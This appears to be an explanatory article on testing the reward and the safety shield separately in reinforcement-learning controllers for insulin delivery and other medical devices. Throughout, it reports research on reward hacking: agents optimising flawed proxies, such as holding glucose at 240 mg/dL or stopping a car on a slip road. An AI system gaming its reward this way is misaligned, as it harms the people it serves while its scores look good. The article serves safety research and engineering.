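# Testing the reward and the safety shield separately in learning controllers for medical devices

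## How a learning controller, its reward and its shield fit together

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to take it for life. Too little insulin lets glucose climb, which over years damages blood vessels, eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much drives glucose down within hours and can kill. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, takes over much of the dosing. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a control algorithm computes a dose, and a pump delivers it. Engineers call this a closed loop because each dose changes the glucose reading used to compute the next one.

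The insulin systems now on sale use older control methods. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, name two that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved and that manufacturers use. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets the dose from the current glucose error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Model predictive control uses a model of the patient to find the best sequence of doses, gives only the first, and searches again when the next reading arrives. Researchers are studying reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, as an alternative. It needs no hand-built model of the patient, and it may spare people from estimating carbohydrates before each meal. Most of the evidence on it comes from simulated patients.

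A learning controller of this kind depends on two designed parts, a reward and a shield. The reward is a number the learner receives at each training step, and the learner adjusts its behaviour to maximise the long-run total. While the device runs, the shield checks each action the controller proposes before it reaches the patient. Either part can be wrong while the other works, so each needs its own tests.

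### One five-minute cycle

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulated insulin system whose parts are easy to tell apart. It recommends extra doses of insulin (boluses) and carbohydrate to eat, while background insulin runs at a fixed rate. The simulated patient always follows these recommendations.

Suppose the sensor reads 150 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood) two hours after a meal, with insulin from the last bolus still active. The software combines this reading with other data into a list of 14 numbers, including the glucose trend, the insulin still active, the carbohydrate not yet absorbed, the time of day and the size of the next scheduled meal. The list does not include the true blood glucose. The simulated sensor lags behind the true value and adds noise, drift and occasional dropouts.

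The policy, or learned rule, uses those 14 numbers to score every available action. Each action pairs a bolus size with an amount of carbohydrate. Suppose a small bolus with no food scores highest. The shield takes the top-scoring bolus sizes, pairs each with every carbohydrate amount, and uses a separate model to predict the patient's glucose under each pair. If the prediction for the small bolus with no food dips to 76 mg/dL, the shield penalises that action. The clinical limit for low glucose is 70, but the shield uses 80 to allow for prediction error.

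The shield subtracts a constant penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the action's score, which is on a logarithmic scale. Even the smallest penalty cuts the odds of the action, relative to an unpenalised one, by a factor of about 150. The action remains possible, whereas other shields forbid it. If glucose has already fallen below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule that uses no prediction takes over and pushes the choice towards rescue carbohydrate and away from any bolus.

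Fixed gates in the simulator then check the chosen action and reject a bolus if the sensor reads below 70, if the last bolus was less than an hour ago, or if the patient has already had eight that day. These gates are a simple shield, and they stay on in the runs that Kwon and colleagues label unshielded. The simulator delivers an accepted bolus with a random error of about 1%. It then advances the equations for the patient's body in one-minute steps for five minutes, the sensor produces a new reading, and the cycle starts again.

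No step in this cycle needs a reward, because the reward is used earlier, in training, and affects the patient only through the policy it produced.

### Two ways to score glucose

Researchers judge the result of many such cycles mainly by time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect how far a reading is outside the range, so 69 counts the same as 35, and 181 the same as 400.

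The risk index repairs this by scoring how dangerous each reading is. For a glucose value G in mg/dL, it is

r = 10 f(G)², with f(G) = 1.509 ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381).

The function f stretches the low end of the glucose scale and compresses the high end. It is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL, negative below that and positive above. Squaring f makes both low and high readings count as risk. The index is about 0 at 112.5 mg/dL, 7.8 at 70, 7.7 at 180 and 20 at 240. The two ends of the target range, 70 and 180, carry nearly equal risk, although 180 is much further from 112.5. A reading of about 52 mg/dL carries the same risk as 240.

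Studies usually report the average of r over a whole run, which again partly hides short, dangerous episodes. Half an hour at 40 mg/dL, a medical emergency, adds about 0.76 to a day's mean r. Staying at a harmless 130 mg/dL all day, instead of at 112.5, adds almost as much.

### What the reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, takes an action, the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, and the agent gradually learns which actions are rewarded in which situations. It has to explore, by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and also exploit what it has found to work. It seeks the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

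Training happens in simulators because the agent has to explore. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy for 5 million five-minute steps, about 47 years of a single virtual patient's life, and an untrained agent doses badly for part of that time.

Their reward combines many judgements in one number, and each weight in it reflects somebody's view of good treatment. At each training step, a simplified model projects glucose two hours ahead, once with the proposed action and once with no action, and the reward credits the action with the drop in predicted danger. The danger formula weighs low glucose more heavily than high. A steady 60 mg/dL scores 1.5 units and a steady 190 scores 0.2, though each is 10 mg/dL outside the range. Smaller terms add a bonus for taking no action while glucose is between 90 and 140, and penalties for each bolus, for boluses close together and for inaction when glucose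 is high.

The choice of discount factor (γ) also reflects a judgment about how much later outcomes should count. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 conference paper by Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, used one-minute steps and a γ of 0.99. At that setting, a low glucose four hours after a dose has about 9% of the weight of one at the time of the dose, even though insulin can act for hours.

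### Cost constraints and shields

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for making reinforcement learning safe into three groups: shaping the reward so that safe actions receive more of it, adding a separate cost function with a limit, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. Papers often call all three "safe reinforcement learning", which hides how differently they work.

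A cost constraint applies during training, when the learner still maximises the reward but only among policies whose expected total cost stays under a limit d. Baldisseri and colleagues set limits of 5% for time below 90 mg/dL and 20% for time above 140, among others. Their training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a penalty weight. The designer doesn't have to guess the right λ, because it adjusts automatically after each simulated episode, rising if the average cost exceeded d and falling if it stayed below, though never under zero.

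In a three-day test on one virtual adult, a learner without constraints kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 88.9% of the time and below 70 for 6.4%, or about an hour and a half each day. The constrained version reached 89.2% in range and never fell below 70. But it spent 45% of its time above 140, more than double its own limit, and across ten virtual adults its time below 90 averaged 7.5%, also over the limit. This kind of constraint influences the policy during training but does not block any particular dose. Even a policy that met a 5% limit exactly could spend twelve hours of one day below the threshold if it had no lows on the other nine days.

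The limit also holds, at best, for the patients in training. Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms on one virtual patient per age group and then tried them on patients the algorithms had never met. For seven of the eight, time in range fell by between 8 and 13 percentage points. (The eighth was poor from the start, at about 37%.)

A shield acts on individual actions while the controller is in use. It can replace a bad action after the policy proposes it, or give the policy a list of permitted actions beforehand. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the shield's safety specification is independent of the agent's learning objective, which makes separate testing possible. They also stress that the shield's guarantees hold only relative to the model used to predict the consequences of actions. If that model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect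 against it. A designer may also train the policy with the shield running.

Real designs do not keep these parts fully separate. In the system of Kwon and colleagues, the cost is the reward's danger formula multiplied by 0.35, so a mistake in the formula would corrupt both. It would not affect the shield, which has its own thresholds and predictor. In the system of Huang and colleagues, the safety limiter discards candidate doses that would take predicted glucose below 54 mg/dL, then picks the remaining dose with the highest predicted reward. If no dose remains, it passes control to a separate safety controller. A fault in the reward could therefore affect the chosen dose even when the limiter works as designed.

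*Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division for implanted heart devices as for diabetes controllers. A learned policy would propose a change of pacing rate, a burst of pacing or no action. Its reward would credit a stable rhythm and penalise inappropriate or high-energy therapy. A supervisor built from validated programming limits would veto any action outside approved bounds. The evidence cited for the learned policy is computational.

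### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a component meets its written requirement, from validation, which is checking whether that requirement is the right one for the patient and the intended use.

A reward needs some verification, because the code can differ from the formula on paper. If one bracket in the risk index is misplaced, so that 1.509 multiplies only the logarithm term, the lowest risk falls at about 25 mg/dL instead of 112.5. A learner trained on that version would earn the most reward by bringing its patient close to death. A programmer can catch this error in minutes by computing a few values. The reward must also be validated, which means checking whether a policy that earns more reward treats people better. This can't be checked by arithmetic, because the reward is itself the written definition of good treatment.

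Kwon and colleagues compared their training signals with standard clinical measures and found that policies with higher reward had more time in range and those with lower cost had a lower risk index. This evidence is useful but limited, because all the policies compared were trained on that same reward and cost, and the clinical measures also use only glucose. The comparison might not have included a policy that earns a high reward through bad treatment, which researchers call reward hacking.

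A shield needs both kinds of check. Its requirement can be exact, for instance that it must penalise every candidate whose predicted glucose drops below 80 mg/dL. Engineers can verify that the software does this and that the predictor is accurate enough for the 10 mg/dL margin, but whether the requirement is right needs a separate check. Kwon and colleagues, for example, switch the predictive check off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made the shield repeatedly call for rescue carbohydrate. That leaves the policy and a few fixed rules in charge in the range where a low is developing. The choice may well be sensible, but verifying that a shield follows it doesn't show whether a patient is better off.

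Unit and integration tests can show that functions and their interfaces behave correctly, but *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* points out that they are not enough to examine how the whole algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism. Researchers use simulated patients to study that interaction.

### The simulated patients

Nearly all the insulin work builds on one simulator, developed by groups at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. It links equations for digestion, insulin absorption and glucose metabolism to models of sensors and pumps, and it can run any control algorithm as the controller. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms.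 The 2026 review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* makes clear that these were animal trials, so the FDA's acceptance did not make simulation a replacement for human studies.

The 2008 version had 300 virtual people: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of parameter values drawn at random from a joint distribution. At the time, good distributions existed only for adults without diabetes, so the developers kept the spread between individuals and shifted some averages, for example by assuming higher insulin sensitivity in children.

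Dalla Man and colleagues also state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator for a single-meal scenario only. A virtual patient's parameters did not change over time, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added daily variation in insulin sensitivity and the early-morning rise in glucose. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that this version also extended the simulator to full days.

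Research teams often use adaptations of the simulator that the FDA accepted. Kwon and colleagues started with 30 virtual patients from Simglucose, a related open-source program, then doubled the rates of carbohydrate absorption and cut insulin sensitivity by a fifth to make type 1 diabetes harder to control. They also added a version of type 2 diabetes. Such changes make the test harder, but the FDA's acceptance of the original simulator does not automatically extend to them.

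The great advantage of simulation is speed. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that a day of closed-loop control can be simulated in under two seconds. It also warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in people. It recommends simulation for trying extreme situations, checking stability and ruling out designs that do not work.

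## Why passing one test says little about the other

Researchers can test a reward or a shield on simulated patients, but they can't test both with a single score from one simulation. The designers of the two parts make different claims, and a result that supports one claim may not be evidence for or against the other.

### Two kinds of claim

A shield's designer claims that, in every situation the device can reach, no action the shield permits leads to a harm on a written list. The list might have a single entry, such as glucose below 54 mg/dL. In the strictest form of the method, described by Könighofer and colleagues, an action is safe only if the controller can still avoid the listed harm afterwards, whatever happens around it. A dose at noon is therefore unsafe if it makes a low at three o'clock unavoidable. Even a thousand uneventful simulated afternoons would not prove the designer's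 claim. One finite record is enough to disprove it, such as a simulated afternoon on which the shield permits a dose and glucose then drops to 50 mg/dL.

Some shields allow a small risk, and the safety claim for these shields is about a probability. One unsafe run doesn't refute that claim, so testers have to calculate the risk or estimate it from many runs.

The designer of a reward claims that policies which score higher treat patients better. One bad afternoon cannot refute this, because a good policy will sometimes get poor results by chance. Testers have to compare policies over many days, including policies trained hard to score well. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulators and measured their performance on the objective each reward stood in for. In five of the nine, harder optimisation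 led to worse performance on the true objective, even though the flawed reward and the true objective usually rose and fell together. Testing only small neural networks would have missed the flaw in a reward for average speed in a motorway simulation. The small networks learned to merge into traffic, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that it never slowed the others down.

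The results also need to be tested against something other than the reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards learned from about 52,000 comparisons between pairs of behaviours predicted new comparisons well. Policies trained on those rewards did badly at the real tasks, yet the learned rewards still scored them above better policies. In a feeding task, the learned reward was higher when the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth was smaller, although success depended on the size of the gap. A signed difference can keep decreasing after the spoon has passed the mouth. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about systems trained on human approval, where training and evaluation tend to fail together if approval is also the test.

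Choosing the objective to test a reward against is itself a decision about treatment. In their glucose simulation, Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who struggles to pay for care, so the true objective was expected cost and the flawed reward was health risk. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead made health risk the true objective and trained on a reward that put the cost of insulin first. A reward could therefore pass one of these tests and fail the other.

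Testing the two claims requires different inputs. The shield needs hostile ones, such as a proposal for more insulin when glucose is at 90 mg/dL and falling and a large dose is still active. A sensible policy would never propose this, but the claim about the shield covers every proposal. The reward needs ordinary days and a wide range of patients, because the claim is about how a policy trained on that reward handles them.

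The two tests also have different pass marks. A strict shield must block every listed harm, and a program can check this by comparing glucose with a limit. Laidlaw and colleagues judge a reward against an existing way of treating the patient, the base policy. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised on the proxy reward does worse than the base policy on the true objective. Deciding what counts as worse requires clinical measures or the judgement of clinicians or patients.

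A shield can even work from a model that leaves out the device's purpose. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose shield prevents collisions. Its designers can leave the destination out of the shield's model because it doesn't affect collisions, but then testing the shield can't show whether parcels arrive. Nor does a reasonable reward show that an agent is safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crossed slippery ground beside lava, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for falling in. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

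Studies of surgical robots rarely report safety evidence, and a high success rate for cutting or suturing can't substitute for it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found that fewer than 3% of the applied ones reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation.

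### Four combinations

In these examples, a reward or a shield is right if its designer's claim about it is true.

When the reward and the shield are both right, the policy keeps glucose in range most of the time. The shield, which counts the insulin still active from earlier doses, intervenes on the rare occasions when an unusual meal leads the policy to propose too much insulin.

Now suppose the reward is wrong and the shield is right. The designers reward the policy for every unit of insulin it saves, and subtract a large amount only if glucose passes 250 mg/dL. The policy earns most by giving just enough insulin to stay under that line with a little room for error, so it holds glucose at 240. The shield acts only on low glucose, blocking any dose that would take the predicted level below 80. No dose that holds a patient at 240 comes near that, and the record looks like this:

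| Measure | Result at a steady 240 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Share of proposed doses the shield changes (intervention rate) | 0% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0% |
| Time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL) | 0% |
| Average risk index | about 20 |

The shield has fully met its requirement, yet the patient's glucose is never at an acceptable level. The shield never intervenes, so switching it off would change nothing. An excellent policy could also produce an intervention rate of 0%, because a classical shield never blocks an agent that already meets the safety requirement, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.) An intervention rate of 0% therefore doesn't show how good the treatment is.

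The 240 example is invented, but Laidlaw and colleagues produced something close to it in simulation, without a shield. Their base policy, which imitated a conventional insulin controller, scored −72.6 thousand on the true objective, where scores nearer zero mean less health risk. The policy trained on the cost-driven reward scored −599.0 thousand. They also show that a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still let glucose end up far outside the healthy range. A check for unusual single doses could easily miss this.

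In the reverse case, the reward is sound but the shield ignores insulin already injected. In training, the policy learned to wait for one dose to work before giving another, so it rarely proposes anything the shield should stop. Time in range is high, and the shield's fault goes unnoticed. Then the device is used on a patient who absorbs insulin more slowly than any in training. An hour after a dose, glucose is still high, so the policy proposes a second dose, and the shield approves it because the current reading is high. Both doses then act together. Kwon and colleagues report that fixed rules often fail to prevent this kind of delayed harm.

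When both the reward and the shield are faulty, one fault can hide the other. If a controller combines the insulin-saving reward with the shield that ignores earlier doses, the policy gives so little insulin that doses never build up, and the only visible problem is high glucose. The designers trace that to the reward and correct it. The new policy gives more insulin, and the shield, which still ignores earlier doses, lets them build up and cause dangerous lows.

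### Whether a verified shield makes the reward irrelevant to safety

A strict shield with a mathematical proof is largely enough to ensure safety against a listed harm, leaving the reward to affect mainly comfort and efficiency. If the shield's model is accurate, no reward, however badly designed, can make the controller cause that harm.

The objection fails for harms the shield is not designed to prevent. Years at a blood glucose of 240 mg/dL cause lasting damage, but a shield against low glucose permits every dose that leads there. It also permits the doses that would hold the patient at 120 mg/dL. The patient's glucose level therefore depends on the policy, and so on the reward used to train it.

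With shields that tolerate some risk, the reward can affect even the listed harm. Könighofer and colleagues describe a controller that chooses four times between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk is meant to stay at or below 10%. At each step, a common type of shield permits the risky action if the controller could still keep the remaining risk within the limit by choosing only the harmless action afterwards. This is always possible, so the shield permits the risky action all four times. The total risk then ranges from zero, for a policy that never takes the risky action, to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, for one that always does. The reward determines which policy training produces. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* finds that shields which judge each step locally provide no safety guarantee, and it proposes others that do.

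### Whether every harm could go into the shield

The natural response to the 240 example is to add high glucose to the shield's list. Laidlaw and colleagues write that constraints can stop an agent with a flawed reward from misbehaving, but that this "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. They were writing about constrained reinforcement learning in general, but the point also applies to a shield, since somebody has to write its list and set its limits.

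Suppose the list for an insulin controller says that glucose must never fall below 70 or rise above 180. After a large meal, carbohydrate can reach the blood faster than injected insulin acts. A dose big enough to keep the peak under 180 may push glucose below 70 three hours later, so there may be no dose that keeps glucose within both limits. Könighofer and colleagues note that nobody can compute a shield when no action is safe, and that the practical answer is to relax the requirement. If the designers raise the upper limit to 250, the policy that holds glucose at 240 meets the requirement again.

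The designers could instead let glucose go high for a while and require it to come back. A finite record can violate "glucose returns to range within three hours" but not "glucose eventually returns to range," because glucose might still return after any number of hours at 240. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes shields that guarantee an agent will eventually reach its goal, with no limit on the number of steps. That guarantee is of little use to a patient, so the designers need a deadline. To set one, they have to decide how much extra risk of a low is acceptable in return for a faster recovery from a high. The weights in a reward express the same trade-off, and a mistake in it does as much harm in a shield as in a reward.

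A longer list can also reduce performance. In another of Könighofer and colleagues' drone simulations, wind could blow the drone into buildings. The shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour and led to a lower final reward than the shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk.

Relying on the shield for good treatment is also a problem because a device has to give insulin to lower high glucose, and choosing the dose is a controller's job. Kwon and colleagues tested a shield with fixed rules that gave correction doses for high glucose, and the results were often worse than with no shield. The corrections overshot and caused lows, the shield treated the lows with food, and glucose rose again.

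The predictive shield penalises doses predicted to cause high or low blood glucose. It usually helped, but it could not correct a poor policy. Policies trained with the PCPO algorithm kept simulated type 1 patients in range only 35% of the time with the shield on, with a risk index of 21, and both figures were almost the same with it off. The shield adjusts the odds among actions the policy already favours, so it can do little when most of those actions are bad.

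### Whether one trial of the whole device covers both

The remaining objection is practical. Patients use the whole device, so why not test the whole device and skip the parts?

A pass is hard to interpret because the trial may hardly have tested the shield. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 patient-days on average. A trial with 100 people over 90 days covers 9,000 patient-days, so there is about a 41% chance that no such proposal occurs. If none does, the trial has tested the policy but not whether the shield blocks dangerous proposals.

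Conversely, a shield can compensate for a policy's shortcomings. In simulated patients with type 2 diabetes who used pumps, one of Kwon and colleagues' algorithms reached 93% time in range with the predictive shield and about 79% without it. Nobody could tell from the 93% alone that about 14 points depended on the shield. If the shield's predictor worked poorly for a particular patient, the device could lose much of the performance measured in the trial.

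A pass also applies only to the policy used in the trial. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail when researchers use it to train a new policy from scratch. A company that retrains its controller on the same reward can't assume the earlier result still holds.

A failure doesn't show which part was at fault. Suppose a patient has a severe low at night. The reward may have put too little weight on lows, or training may have failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. The patient may have differed from those in training. The shield may have had a poor predictor, a coding error or a limit set too low. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that, even without a shield, a trained policy's results cannot show whether the reward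 was wrong or the optimisation failed. They add that such results apply only to the environment where the policy was tested.

Of the eight algorithms in Kwon and colleagues' comparison, only PCPO did badly even on its training patients. The other seven, trained on the same reward and cost, reached between 83% and 89% time in range, which suggests that the problem was PCPO's training method and not the reward. A team that had tried only PCPO might well have blamed the reward and redesigned it.

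A trial of the whole device still shows things that separate tests cannot. It exposes the device to real meals, illness, sensor faults and people who forget to announce what they eat, all at once. It can reveal problems in how the parts work together, even when each works alone, and it measures patient outcomes, which cannot be determined from either designer's written requirements. A serious failure is reason enough to stop using the device, even before anyone knows which part caused it. Investigators can narrow the search if they record every proposed dose next to the dose the pump delivered. Both parts need examining if the policy proposed a harmful dose and the shield let it through, but the investigation can start with the shield if it replaced a safe dose with a harmful one.

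## What mathematics can establish about a reward

A reward is a formula, so designers can prove some things about it before training a policy. The proofs compare the reward with a reference, which may be the true objective, an earlier version of the reward or a written requirement.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can maximise a proxy reward with no risk of making the true objective worse. They call a pair of rewards, such as the proxy and the true objective, hackable if some change of policy raises one but lowers the other, and unhackable if no such change exists.

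Suppose the true objective for an insulin controller subtracts 3 points for every low glucose reading and 1 point for every high one, because lows are more dangerous. The proxy is time in range, which gives 1 point for every reading in range. In 100 readings, policy A has 2 lows and 20 highs, and policy B has 6 lows and 14 highs. B has more time in range (80% against 78%) but a lower score on the true objective (−32 against −26). The two rewards are therefore hackable, meaning that switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one.

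A better proxy would not solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random with set probabilities), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to write as the true objective, and one that scores them all alike is useless for training.

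The reason is that a policy's total reward is linear in its visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The total is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions, so the reward R(s, a) is the weight on each visit. If two rewards weight visits in different proportions, some exchange of visits raises one total and lowers the other. Going from A to B replaces six high readings with four low readings and two in range, which gains 2 points on the proxy and loses 6 on the true objective.

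The proof is short for controllers that may toss a weighted coin at the start of treatment. If two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. If the coin selects the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, the expected score under either reward rises linearly with λ. Suppose another policy matches the mixture at λ = 0.6 on the true objective but at λ = 0.8 on the proxy. The mixture at λ = 0.7 then scores higher than that policy on the true objective but lower on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so both rank all policies identically. Policies without memory can't remember the result of the toss, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for them with a longer argument.

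The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that training discards the rest. It applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best score, however small, and to policies that are nearly but not quite deterministic. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, where Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy different from the true objective always exists. In their example, a robot decides which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, while one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The finite result applies to a company choosing between five finished controllers, but not to a learner adjusting the probabilities of its actions.

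The theorem is weak evidence against any particular reward, because almost every reward is hackable in this sense, including many that work well. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true objective, though training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Designers can't expect to prove a reward safe for every policy, so they have to validate the policy that training produces.

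### How much improvement a good proxy guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy reward tracks the true reward in the situations that an existing treatment, the base policy, normally produces. To check this, a designer runs the base policy, records both rewards at every step, and computes the correlation r between them. The reward counts as a correlated proxy if r is above zero.

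If a new policy then scores higher on the proxy, the least it can have improved on the true objective is given by

T ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The true improvement, T, is the new policy's average true reward per step minus the base policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward across the base policy's steps. P is the same quantity computed with the proxy reward. Neither depends on the units of the rewards.

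The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time across combinations of state and action. For each combination, the difference between the two policies' shares of time is squared and divided by the base policy's share, and χ² is the sum of the results. The division gives more weight to situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose glucose under the base policy is low 3% of the time, in range 70% and high 27%. A new policy that shifts ten percentage points from high to in range has a χ² of about 0.05, while one that shifts them from high to low has a χ² of 0.37. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy reaches a situation that the base policy never does.

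The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variation that has no linear relation to the true reward. Any gain on the proxy is r times the true gain plus the gain in this unrelated part. The unrelated part can grow by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so the proof subtracts that amount from P and divides by r to get a lower bound on the true gain.

When r = 0.9 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, a χ² of 1 gives a subtracted term of √0.19, or 0.44, and the bound guarantees a true improvement of about 0.63 standard deviations. This is the most it can guarantee for such a gain, which needs a χ² of at least 1. The bound falls to zero at a χ² of about 5.3. At a χ² of 10, the subtracted term is 1.38 and the bound is about −0.42, so the policy may be better than the base policy or worse by up to 0.42 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the largest improvement the bound can guarantee for the same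 proxy gain is 0.27 standard deviations.

Real gains would usually be much smaller. In the insulin example, one standard deviation of the proxy is 46 percentage points of time in range, but time in range can rise only 30 points above the base policy's level. The correlation in this example is 0.86. The table shows the bound for policies A and B, and for a policy C that causes many more lows.

| Policy | Low | High | Time in range (proxy) | True objective, per 100 readings | χ² | Guaranteed T | Actual T |
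|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3% | 27% | 70% | −36 | – | – | – |
| A | 2% | 20% | 78% | −26 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| B | 6% | 14% | 80% | −32 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C | 10% | 15% | 75% | −45 | 0.22 | −0.15 | −0.14 |

Policy C is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it does better than the base policy on the proxy and worse on the true objective. Its χ² is small, but so is its gain on the proxy, so the bound correctly gives no assurance. Policy B is not reward hacking by that definition, even though A and B together make the rewards hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

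The bound also suggests training a learner to maximise the proxy minus a penalty that grows with the square root of χ², which keeps it near situations where the proxy is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in several simulators, including one for glucose control. They had to estimate χ² with a neural network, so the proof doesn't cover the trained policies exactly. They also proved that almost no penalty based only on differences in actions can give this kind of guarantee, because small changes in dose can add up.

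A negative bound doesn't prove that a proxy is bad. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, yet the bound is zero or less for every policy.

The main difficulty is computing r, which requires some measure of the true objective at each step. A designer who had a complete measure could train on it directly. In a simulator, researchers declare one formula to be the true objective. For real patients, they would need a substitute, such as clinicians' rankings of courses of treatment, and the resulting estimate of r would have some error. An error of 0.1 can change the sign of the bound. With a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a χ² of 5, the bound is just above zero at r = 0.9 and about −0.43 at r = 0.8.

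### Edits that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, since an agent learns slowly when its mistakes affect the reward only hours later. A bonus can also change what the agent learns to do. Suppose an insulin controller earns extra reward equal to any fall in the risk index and loses nothing when the index rises. Each time glucose falls from 240 to 180 mg/dL, the index drops from 20 to 7.7 and the controller earns about 12 points. The policy can collect the bonus repeatedly by letting glucose climb and bringing it down again.

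Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus never changes which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the patient moves from state s to state s′. In the insulin example, Φ could be the negative of the risk index, so that safer states have higher potential. The controller then receives a bonus when risk falls and a penalty of about the same size when risk rises by the same amount.

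When the bonuses are added up over a long run, each later state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and the two cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any other bonus that depends on the state, the action and the next state, there is some environment and original reward for which adding the bonus changes which policy is best.

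This gives a reviewer an exact check on an edited reward. If the difference between the old and new versions has the potential-based form, the edit hasn't changed the goal. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the goal unchanged. The reward of Kwon and colleagues, which credits a dose with a drop in predicted danger, doesn't have the potential-based form, because it compares forecasts with and without the dose rather than one state with the next. If a simulation stops early because glucose becomes dangerously low, the potential of the final state doesn't cancel, so the designer has to set it to zero.

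Even a reward edit that leaves the best policy unchanged can change the policy that training produces, since learners rarely find the best policy exactly. A team that makes such an edit still has to test the new policy. If the original reward was wrong, the edited one is wrong in the same way, because it has the same best policy.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Most edits do not have this exact form, and a team may want to know how far its new reward is from the old one. Comparing the formulas number by number would be misleading, because two rewards can look very different and still have the same best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) to avoid this problem.

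Computing the distance between two rewards takes two steps. The first adjusts each reward by averages over randomly drawn states and actions, which removes any potential-based bonus. The second computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions from one state to the next. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by a potential-based bonus and a positive scale factor, and 1 for rewards that are exact opposites.

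In the insulin example, the distance between the true objective and the time-in-range proxy is 0.35 if low, in-range and high readings are weighted equally. It is 0.27 if they are weighted by how often they occur under the base policy, because the two rewards disagree mainly about lows, which are rare under that policy. The choice of transitions is therefore a judgement about which situations matter, and a team can make a reward look closer to its reference by sampling few dangerous situations.

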